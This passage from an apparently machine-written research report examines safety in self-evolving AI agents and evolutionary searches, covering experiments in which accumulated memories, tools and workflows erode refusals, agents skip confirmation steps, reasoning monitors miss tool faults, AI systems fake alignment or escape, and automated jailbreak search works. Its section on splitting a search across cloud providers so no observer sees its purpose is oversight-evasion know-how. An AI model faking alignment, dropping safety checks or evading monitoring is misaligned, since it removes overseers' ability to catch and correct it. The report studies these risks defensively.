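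People wrote those memories, so the experiment shows that misleading experience can corrupt an agent but not how often agents collect it. A smaller simulation suggests that agents do sometimes collect it. A customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, then gave a refund to someone who didn't deserve one and received a high rating for it. By round 60 the agent had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose sharply.

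**Tools.** In each of 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless task, for which it might build a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. For example, one tool unpacked archive files, and the archive in the second task might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

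The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn these into tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, but it rejected only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the prompt told it to assess whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0%.

AFlow searches for the best workflow, or arrangement of steps, for a group of agents. It started with a single step that wrote an answer and ran for 20 iterations on ordinary coding problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for malware.

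The memory and workflow experiments both used RedCode-Gen, so their results can be compared. The researchers also tried a simple prompt change in each. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions, and told AFlow's combining step to pay attention to safety.

| Agent | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After, with changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
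| SE-Agent (memory) | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's loop made an already unsafe agent less safe, while SE-Agent's loop made a very safe agent unreliable. In both cases, a sentence in a prompt recovered some of the lost safety, but far from all of it.

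These benchmarks have limits beyond their size. RedCode-Gen consists of blatant requests for malware, which most users never make. Language models did much of the judging, and the models tested are now one or more generations old. More seriously, several of the experiments don't show what an unevolved agent would have done.

### How much of the harm comes from looping

The test with malicious GitHub projects measures a fault of the underlying model. A model that can't spot hidden malware will miss it whether the agent is evolving or doing a single job, though an evolving agent may keep the malicious tool and reuse it. The 65.5% figure is harder to interpret because models write insecure code anyway. To find out how much reusing tools added, Shao and colleagues would have needed a second group of agents that wrote fresh code for each task. The evidence on memory is better, because the same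 model was almost perfectly safe without its accumulated strategies. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those particular strategies from the effect of filling the prompt with any long text about coding.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by pairing each evolving agent with one that couldn't change itself. The agents acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They first did tasks that encouraged them to save a new rule, memory or tool, and then tasks where relying on it could do harm. For example, a rule to include all relevant details might help with a medical appointment but leak private information in a reply to an employer. The study tested three recent models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

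In the headline result, evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and unevolved agents failed none. The zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. An automated process rewrote each task up to five times to find versions that the evolved agent failed and its unevolved partner handled safely. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, much like the automated red-teaming that developers use, but it can't show how much more often evolved agents fail.

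Das and colleagues also counted the results for every version of every task, including those that the process rejected. Both kinds of agent attempted 3,435 of these. The evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unevolved agents 833 times (24.3%). The published counts are enough to work out how the failures overlapped:

| | Unevolved agent failed | Unevolved agent stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
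| **Evolved agent failed** | 591 | 514 |
| **Evolved agent stayed safe** | 242 | 2,088 |

More than half of the evolved agents' failures came on tasks where the unevolved partner also failed. In the other 514 cases (top right), only the evolved agent failed. Some of these failures are due to chance, because agents behave somewhat randomly, and the 242 cases in which only the unevolved agent failed give a rough idea of how many. Subtracting 242 from 514 leaves 272 failures, about a quarter of the evolved agents' total, as the net effect of letting the agents change themselves.

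Even that estimate is probably too high for ordinary use, because the process was still steering towards tasks that only the evolved agents failed. Evolving also helped the agents, which completed 47.2% of the final test tasks compared with 35.7% for their partners. Looping seems to add a moderate amount of harm to a model that already has many faults. The choice of model also matters a lot. In the final tests, the evolved agents based on Kimi K2.5 failed about twice as often as those based on GPT-5.6 Luna.

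The failure rate also depended on the kind of change. Evolved tools and skills led to failure in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to an agent's operating rules and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent built a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked, though it should have done so by default. Unlike a mistake in a single answer, a mistake in a tool recurs whenever an agent uses it.

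### Do inherited human norms make these loops safer?

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and threw out unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues use it to illustrate how much self-improving systems need a reliable source of judgment. Foundation models now supply some of that judgment. They have learned from human writing which solutions are reasonable, and developers have trained them to refuse certain requests and respect people's privacy.

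The best argument that discovery loops are safer than earlier kinds of evolutionary search is that a well-trained model proposes fewer harmful changes than random mutation, which does not filter them out. SE-Agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it accumulated any strategies. An agent evolved from scratch would start with no norms against complying. A model can also explain its proposals and inspect other agents' code for cheating, as Vesper's reviewer does.

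The same training gives the model much real-world competence. Agents that evolved in a simulated world of food and water can't do anything outside it, however ruthless they become. An agent in a discovery loop can already run commands, write working software and search the internet for tools. When SE-Agent's refusals weakened, it could produce the harmful code because it had learned how from human data. Good norms make a harmful act less likely, but a more competent agent can do more damage if it commits one.

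Selection may also work directly against the norms. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to research on a "safety tax", in which safety training makes a model somewhat worse at reasoning. If this applies to the agents in a loop that scores only task performance, the loop will tend to favour variants that have lost some of their caution. This can happen even when caution doesn't impair reasoning, because an agent that stops to ask for permission finishes fewer tasks than one that goes ahead. Das and colleagues saw agents treat lessons about urgency or completeness as permission to skip confirmation.

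The strength of the argument from norms depends on the comparison. An agent evolved without human data would probably be more dangerous than an equally capable one in a discovery loop. But human norms don't make the loop safer than the same foundation model in an ordinary product, because both start with those norms. The loop can only preserve or weaken them, and in these experiments it mostly weakened them.

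### Keeping the norms in place

When a loop retrains the model itself, one remedy is more safety training afterwards. Shao and colleagues tried this on the smaller Absolute-Zero model and raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's rate before self-training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) instead protects the model while it changes. It identifies a safety circuit, the part of the network most responsible for safe behaviour, and uses a KL penalty to keep that part close to its original state while the rest evolves freely. This preserved more safety than training towards an explicit safety goal, with little loss of ability. Similar anchoring helped evolution strategies.

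An anchor inside the model can't help much when the model never changes and the harm comes from a new memory or tool. For those cases, Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks the response if it finds an unresolved risk. On Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses that came from changes to rules or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools. The agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. Developers would also need access to the reasoning, which some companies encrypt.

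Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent saves it, and checking it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, though they haven't tested this. The repeated checks are probably as important as the first scan. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, defences designed for a single round of fine-tuning give only temporary protection, because the loop keeps learning from the same signals that caused the harmful behaviour.

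## What outer-loop search costs and who can see it

If few people can afford an outer loop powerful enough to matter, and outsiders can easily spot those who try, evolved meta-learning adds little to total danger even if each system it produces is less safe. Clune acknowledged that AI-generating algorithms would need a great deal of computation, but he also thought small teams could start work on them immediately. Both can be true because the computation required depends heavily on what the search has to train.

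### How the cost adds up

The compute for a search is roughly

C = G × N × L

where G is the number of generations, N the number of candidates in each generation, and L the compute needed to train and test one candidate (one inner loop). The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A search with 100 generations of 100 candidates, each needing 10²² FLOP, uses

100 × 100 × 10²² = 10²⁶ FLOP

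Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁴ FLOP. Each candidate in the example gets a hundredth of that. At Olmo 3's speed and price, the whole search would use about 110 million H100 chip-hours and cost around $220 million.

A developer who put the same 10²⁶ FLOP into one model could train it with 10,000 times as much compute as any candidate in the search. This is the main reason to expect the outer-loop route to be slower. The comparison is a little unfair to outer loops because pipeline developers also train many experimental models and discard most of them, though usually at a small scale before one large run.

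The search would also be slow. Candidates in the same generation can train in parallel, but the next generation can't start until they have been scored. If every candidate needed a full 56-day Olmo 3 run, 100 generations of 100 candidates would take more than 15 years, even if each generation trained in parallel. The 10,000 runs would cost $27.5 billion.

Searching for a learning algorithm can also add to L. Clune notes that this kind of meta-learning has to train on many tasks and often calculates gradients through the entire learning process. In 2019, the computation and memory required limited how hard and how long the tasks could be, and how many outer steps researchers could run.

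### Cheaper ways to score candidates

Multiplying the three numbers gives a high estimate, because a search can reject most candidates long before they finish training. Suppose that all 100 candidates in a generation get 1% of the full training, the best 10 get a 10% run, and only the best one gets a full run. Each generation then costs

100 × 10²⁰ + 10 × 10²¹ + 1 × 10²² = 3 × 10²² FLOP

instead of 10²⁴. The total for 100 generations falls from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a saving of about 97%. Researchers can also estimate where a short run is heading. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes methods that predict a network's final performance from the early part of its learning curve.

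Another shortcut is to let candidates share parameters. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* that earlier searches trained every network fully, measured its accuracy and then discarded its parameters. They instead built one large network in which each candidate was a different path. Candidates shared parameters wherever their paths overlapped, so none had to be trained from scratch. The software alternated between training these shared parameters and training a controller that chose the paths.

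"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" reports searches that took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. The best network misclassified 2.89% of images in a standard test. A network from an earlier search, which used 450 GPUs for three to four days, misclassified 2.65%.

The compute used by several architecture searches shows how quickly such methods spread. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) gives the figures for the most compute-intensive search, and *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) gives those for AmoebaNet-A and GDAS.

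| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Early reinforcement learning search (2017) | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 |
| NASNet (2018) | 450 GPUs for 3–4 days | 1,350–1,800 |
| AmoebaNet-A (2019) | 450 GPUs for 7 days | 3,150 |
| Shared parameters (Pham and colleagues) | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | Under 0.7 |
| GDAS (2019) | 1 GPU for under 4 hours | About 0.17 |

These ratios are only approximate because the GPUs and tasks differed, but the compute needed to find a good small image network fell by a factor of thousands within about two years.

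A third method, surrogate scoring, trains a small model to predict a candidate's score from its design. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), fitting the surrogate took a few minutes. A search that sampled 2,000 architectures in each round finished in about nine hours on one GPU. Sampling 5,000 took about 21 hours and did not obviously improve the results.

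These shortcuts save less than the headline figures suggest. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reported that scoring an image network with shared parameters took about 0.8 minutes, but cautioned that the scores can be noisy and that the total compute was hard to establish. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reported that one search with shared parameters took about as much compute as fully training four to eight networks. Four to eight training runs are trivial for an image classifier that trains in under two hours, but not for a language model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

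Sharing parameters is also harder when the search is for a learning rule, because each test must measure how well a learner does from the start. Short tests pose a safety risk because they favour candidates that improve quickly and can miss behaviour that appears only late in training.

### Natural evolution as an upper extreme

Nobody knows how many candidates a search for general AI would need to try, so forecasters have used the computation behind natural evolution as a high-end estimate.

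The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. The research group Epoch AI explains that Cotra counted the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computation per second as a nematode, a tiny worm. With about 10⁴ FLOP per second for each ancestor, over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives

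10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

At Olmo 3's prices, that much computation would cost about two billion times the world's yearly economic output.

Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast of the compute needed to train general AI. She gave 65% to three estimates based on training a brain-sized neural network, which centred on about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. Another 10% went to a "genome anchor" of about 10³³ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the evolution estimate. It assumes an evolution-like process that uses gradients to search far more efficiently. The compute an evolution-like search needs therefore depends enormously on how much more efficient it is than blind mutation.

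Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already made a similar calculation, starting with insects. They multiplied 10¹⁹ living insects by 10⁵ neurons each, then added a factor of ten for other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating these over a billion years of evolution, in a single year of computer time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Over the year, this adds up to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's figure. (The lower end looks too low, since the inputs in the paper give a result about 1,000 times higher.)

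Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, wouldn't provide enough computing power for a straightforward simulation of evolution. But engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence, the same lethal mutations kept recurring, and much of the selection was driven by contests such as those between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

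Those three guesses lead to very different conclusions. Starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, which is still far out of reach. A saving of 10 leaves 10³¹, and a saving of 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a single H100 could do in less than a minute. Nobody believes finding general AI would take that little compute, but we can't use the estimate to determine how hard an intelligently designed search would be.

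One reason 10⁴¹ might be too low is that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere. If only one planet in a million with Earth's opportunities produced it, a search would need about a million evolutions' worth of compute on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections to Cotra's figure, including an adjustment of up to this size for selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom found that the strength of this objection depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. One common set of assumptions supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but under others the evidence is still consistent with its being extremely hard to evolve.

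Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate counts neurons but not their environment. Evolution took place in an existing environment, but a programmer has to simulate one, which Sempere thinks could add many orders of magnitude to the computing required. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same problem and thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a close copy of nature, and would need far less computing. This is plausible, since AI systems already learn a good deal from games and mathematics, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in such an environment.

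Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection but found it difficult, so they instead estimated how much computation life could have done with all the sunlight that reached Earth. Their upper limit was 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP assuming the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ assuming that of a whole human body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate, so her figure for the organisms looks high enough. The calculation doesn't address Sempere's objection, however, because simulating rivers and weather takes computation that real rivers and weather don't perform.

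Forecasts of what people could afford have also proved inaccurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines spending, chip prices and better algorithms.

### Loops that start from a finished model

A search that starts with a pretrained model avoids most of this cost because someone else has already paid to train the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. That is about $275 for each of its 80 iterations.

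Testing accounted for much of the cost. Running an agent on its first 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The loop gave weak agents only a short test; testing all 80 new agents on the full 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. On Polyglot, where a cheaper model did the work, 60 tasks cost $5. Two simpler versions of the loop, one with a fixed improver and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 per SWE-bench run but stopped improving sooner.

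These loops are cheap only while the foundation model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the model's training scripts, but they left this out because training a foundation model takes so much compute. If each of the 80 iterations included a complete Olmo 3 training run, the cost would rise from $22,000 to about $220 million.

ES does change the model, but it is cheap for a similar reason. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the Countdown puzzle, they used 30 variants, 500 iterations and 200 training questions. If every variant answered every question each time, that makes 3 million answers. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so with a 7-billion-parameter model and, say, 1,000 tokens per question and answer, the total is

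3,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Pretraining a model of that size on as much text as Olmo 3 processed would take about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much. ES doesn't necessarily use less computation than the gradient method it replaces. Qiu and colleagues report that ES usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training evaluations, but in Hoy and colleagues' tests it used more computation than GRPO.

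The search for a reinforcement learning rule was more expensive because its outer loop had to train agents from scratch. Oh and colleagues describe a system that handled hundreds of agents in parallel, and several techniques for reducing the memory and computation needed for meta-gradients. Their project page doesn't give a total cost, so it is hard to say exactly where the search falls between a $22,000 loop and a frontier training run.

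They found that the rule also works for agents with many more parameters and much more data than the ones used to discover it. A developer can therefore search with small learners and use the result on large ones, which keeps L low. Other people can use the rule without running the search, because the team published the code and a finished version of the rule under a licence that allows anyone to use them.

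This route is slower when the search trains every candidate from scratch, especially if it resembles a replay of evolution. A search loop around an existing model isn't slower, and can produce a noticeably more capable agent in two weeks.

### What makes computation visible

Large amounts of computation leave physical and financial traces. A few companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips, so their sales records show roughly where the chips go. The data centres that hold the chips need land, cooling and large power connections, and anyone with satellite images can watch them being built. When developers rent chips, the cloud company has records of their billing and usage.

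A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be hard to hide from all of these. At Olmo 3's efficiency, it would occupy about 50,000 H100s for three months, and the chips alone would draw about 35 megawatts. The chips would also need very fast connections to each other, because ordinary training constantly combines gradients from all of them.

But none of these traces shows what a computation is for. A power company can't tell language model training from an evolutionary search, and a cloud company may know only how many chips a customer rented and for how long. To find out the purpose, governments need developers to report what they are doing, and under the main reporting rules, training compute determines who must report.

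### What the legal thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers who break them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model comparably capable.

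California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires their developers to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including sending the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use could include running a discovery loop.

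Both laws count the compute behind a model, not the compute behind a project. Their wording treats the parts of a search differently:

| Compute spent on | EU AI Act | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the model | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training candidates that the search discards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
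| Running the finished model for users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Discarded candidates matter most for outer loops. In the example at the start of this section, the whole search used 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times the EU threshold and equal to California's. The winning candidate used only 10²² FLOP, so if regulators count it alone, it falls below the EU threshold by a factor of 1,000 and below California's by a factor of 10,000.

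The case for counting the whole search is stronger under the EU AI Act, because its recitals count compute used in activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. A developer could reply that the losing candidates were separate models. California's act refers to the original training run and later changes to the same model, which suggests counting only the winning candidate.

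Inference (running a trained model) is also hard to classify. In ES and other reinforcement learning, the model's practice answers are part of fine-tuning, so they should count under both laws. The Darwin Gödel Machine also runs a model thousands of times to make a better agent, but it never changes the model's parameters, and neither threshold is written for that kind of improvement.

Small changes to someone else's model rarely create new duties either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is nearly 2,000 times the estimated compute for ES fine-tuning.

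Some evolved systems might fall outside the legal definitions no matter how much compute they used. California defines a foundation model partly by its training on a broad dataset, and agents evolved in a simulated world might have no dataset. The EU's definition fits such agents better because it depends more on how many different tasks a model can do. But it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which is when a search would be running.

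### Splitting a search into small jobs

A search is unusually easy to divide. Each of the example's 10,000 candidates would need about 11,000 chip-hours, or 64 H100s for a week. The jobs within a generation don't have to communicate with each other while they run, because each one only receives a design at the start and returns a score at the end. They can therefore run in different cities or under different accounts.

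With 100 candidates training at once, the search would use 6,400 chips for about two years. If the developer divided it among ten cloud companies, each would see an ordinary customer renting 640 chips and running jobs of 10²² FLOP. A company with its own large data centres might not need to rent chips, and the jobs would look like the rest of its research.

Rules based on cluster size could miss this too. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or around 100,000 H100s. The example search would have stayed far below that threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

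ES could be even easier to distribute across machines. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed behind each variant's noise, since a computer can regenerate the noise from the seed. In principle, machines that hold the same model need to exchange only 30 seeds and 30 scores after each iteration, which is less than a kilobyte, while an ordinary gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes. ES also needs little more memory than running the model, and Qiu and colleagues mention distributing it across data centres as a way to speed it up.

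Splitting a search among cloud companies hides its purpose better than its size. The search in the example would still cost about $220 million, and an investigator with records from all ten companies might notice that the jobs shared a customer, software or source of money. But no single company would have all of those records, and neither law requires anyone to combine them.

Falling costs will make more searches affordable. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine fell at that rate, a $22,000 run would cost about $1,700 after one year and $130 after two. Developers might spend the savings on longer searches, but a hobbyist would soon be able to afford one of the original size.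 Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less training compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold misses increasingly capable systems over time.

### Which of the five cases outsiders could see

The five cases compared at the start of the report differ greatly in who could notice them:

| Case | Approximate scale | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline (Ettinger and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining | The chip owner or cloud company; also regulators and satellite analysts if the run were 100 times larger |
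| ES fine-tuning (Qiu and colleagues) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model | Probably nobody outside the project |
| Learned update rule (Oh and colleagues) | Hundreds of agents in parallel | The chip owner or cloud company during the search; nobody when others reuse the rule |
| Foundation-model discovery loop (Zhang and colleagues) | $22,000 and two weeks | The company that supplies the model |
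| Agents evolved from scratch (Bejjani and colleagues) | Up to 3 × 10⁹ FLOP each time all the agents act | Nobody at this size; almost everyone at the scale of natural evolution |

The discovery loop's visibility depends more on a single observer, the model's supplier, than any other loop's does. When researchers use a commercial model, the supplier receives every request and could look for agents that repeatedly edit their own code. It receives none of those requests if researchers download an open model and run it on their own chips.

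The claim about easy detection fits agents evolved from scratch best, but only at a scale nobody has tried. Bejjani and colleagues' 60,000 agents had at most about 25,000 parameters each, so a million rounds of decisions would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting the compute needed to simulate their world. One modern chip could do that in seconds. A search large enough to evolve general intelligence would probably need far more compute, and whoever ran it would have to buy or rent the chips long before anyone knew whether it would work.

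## Whether selection can favour safe systems

An outer loop trains many candidates that nobody will use. This takes a lot of compute, but it also gives developers a large pool from which they could select for safety as well as ability.

### What a large population adds

Someone running a search can discard a candidate that behaves badly and still have hundreds left. They can compare a lineage that became unsafe with its close relatives to find the change responsible. They can also return to a branch that split off before the lineage became unsafe.

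Pipeline developers also select, by saving checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) and deciding which to develop further. Anthropic, for example, went back to an earlier version of Mythos 5 to test a change in its training environments. But developers usually have only a few checkpoints from any one run, and these probably share many faults because they share an architecture and most of their training data. A population with several distinct lineages is more likely to include some candidates without a given fault. However, selection can destroy this variety. In the transaction-scheduling search described earlier, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit.

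Returning to an earlier branch also helps only if the search then takes a better course. Sheth and colleagues note that small changes can send an open-ended system in a very different direction. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring this by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with a different random seed. If nearly all the copies became unsafe, restarting from that point would be a poor remedy.

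Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search produces 1,000 candidates and 50 of them are unsafe. A safety test catches 90% of the unsafe candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. On average, 5 unsafe candidates and 902.5 safe ones pass, so the unsafe share of those that pass is

5 / (5 + 902.5) ≈ 0.55%

The test has cut the unsafe share from 5% to about 0.55%, but it would do the same for a hand-designed pipeline. If a pipeline produces one model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, and that model passes the test, the chance also falls to 0.55%.

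A failed test has smaller consequences for developers searching a population than for the developer of a single model. The single model has a 9.25% chance of failing the test, and its developer must then retrain it, scrap it or find a reason to release it anyway. The search will lose about 92 candidates and still have more than 900, so its developers have less reason to dispute a bad result.

Testing a candidate can do harm before the search rejects it. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find good candidates without ever running a catastrophic one. They propose harmless practice problems, such as finding as many new ways as possible for a simulated robot to move without ever trying one that makes it hit a wall.

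### When the survivors reproduce

So far the search has selected only once. Now suppose that the five unsafe candidates share a trait that the test can't detect, and that the trait gives them 20% more offspring per generation than the safe candidates. This is the earlier calculation about cheating programs with a smaller advantage:

odds of being unsafe after t generations = (5 / 902.5) × 1.2ᵗ

After 20 generations the odds are about 0.21 to 1, so 17.5% of the population is unsafe. By generation 29, more than half is.

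This result assumes that the advantage never changes, that all offspring inherit the trait, and that safe parents never have unsafe offspring. It also assumes that a candidate that passes the test once will pass it again, and so will its descendants. It ignores luck, which matters when only five candidates are unsafe. If the number of offspring varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, there is about a 15% chance that all five unsafe lines die out.

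Changing the tests or the trait's effect greatly changes the outcome. In the table, a "fresh" test is one whose mistakes are independent of those of every earlier test. Each fresh test also rejects 5% of the safe candidates.

| Later testing | Effect of the trait on offspring | Unsafe share after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Same test | 20% more | 17.5% |
| Same test, plus one fresh test after generation 10 that catches 90% | 20% more | 2.2% |
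| Fresh test every generation that catches 10% | 20% more | 6.7% |
| Fresh test every generation that catches 90% | 20% more | Practically zero |
| Same test | None | 0.55% |
| Same test | 20% fewer | 0.006% |

A fresh test doesn't have to be very good. To cancel the 20% advantage, its catch rate c has to satisfy

1.2 × (1 − c) / 0.95 = 1

which gives c ≈ 21%. A mediocre test that makes new mistakes each time is therefore worth more over a long search than an excellent one that always has the same blind spot. Unfortunately, tests written by the same people and scored by the same language model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

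The last two rows of the table show why it matters whether an unsafe trait helps performance. If the trait makes a candidate worse at its task, ordinary selection removes it without a safety test. But skipping a permission check often saves time, so selection may favour candidates that skip it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore recommends adding security checks to the selection step, though this works only for violations the checks can detect.

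Testing candidates one at a time can also miss a change in the population as a whole. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lineage fails 1% of safety tests and another fails 4%, and that the second makes up 10% of the population. The overall failure rate is 1.3%. Both lineages' failure rates then fall, to 0.9% and 3.6%, but the second lineage reproduces faster and grows to 60% of the population. The overall rate still rises to about 2.5%.

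Traits that help a candidate pass the test are the hardest to remove. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world in which people decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and copy. Some systems in the model are aligned. A "display" type pursues its own ends but looks aligned, and an "escape" type copies itself outside the channels that people control. Both behaviours put a system at some disadvantage. In a contest like this, human selection should favour real alignment only if pretending and escaping disadvantage a system more than being aligned does. Pretending is less of a disadvantage when the test is easy to fool.

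Developers can't tell whether selection is favouring safer systems unless they keep good records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording both accepted and rejected candidates, along with the version of the evaluator that judged them. If the evaluator changes as the agents do, a higher score may only mean that the standard has changed, so the survey recommends comparing generations on a fixed set of safety tests. It also recommends measuring how much useful work agents do, since an agent could look safe by doing almost nothing. A long search needs new tests as well, because a fixed set can keep missing the same problems.

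### Using search to find failures

Open-ended search can help supply those new tests. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used it to find prompts that make language models give harmful answers. It arranged the prompts in a ten-by-ten grid, by category of harm, such as criminal planning, and style of attack, such as role play.

In each round, the software takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell to improve, usually one whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the second cell, changing first the harm and then the style. The software drops the rewrite if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the model under test answers it, and another language model judges whether this answer is more harmful than the one the second cell's current prompt produced. If it is, the rewrite replaces the current prompt. A trick that works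 for one crime may need only small changes to work for another, so each success can lead to more.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Removing the rule against similar prompts raised the success rate against Llama 2 to 99% but made the prompts much more alike.

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make Llama 2 safer. They ran the search 15 times, fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate on those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts it found succeeded.

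The difference between 0.3% and 39% shows how misleading a fixed test can be. The 300 prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same kind of search, which had attacked the model's old weaknesses. A new search could look for the weaknesses that remained. The fine-tuning still helped a good deal, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect alternating between search and training to help more.

A system like this needs people to define the categories in advance. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) leaves more of that work to a model. A "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, and the same model can play both roles. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new kind of task and writes code to present and score it. If the task is different enough from the most similar tasks in the archive, the subject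 attempts it several times. The system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

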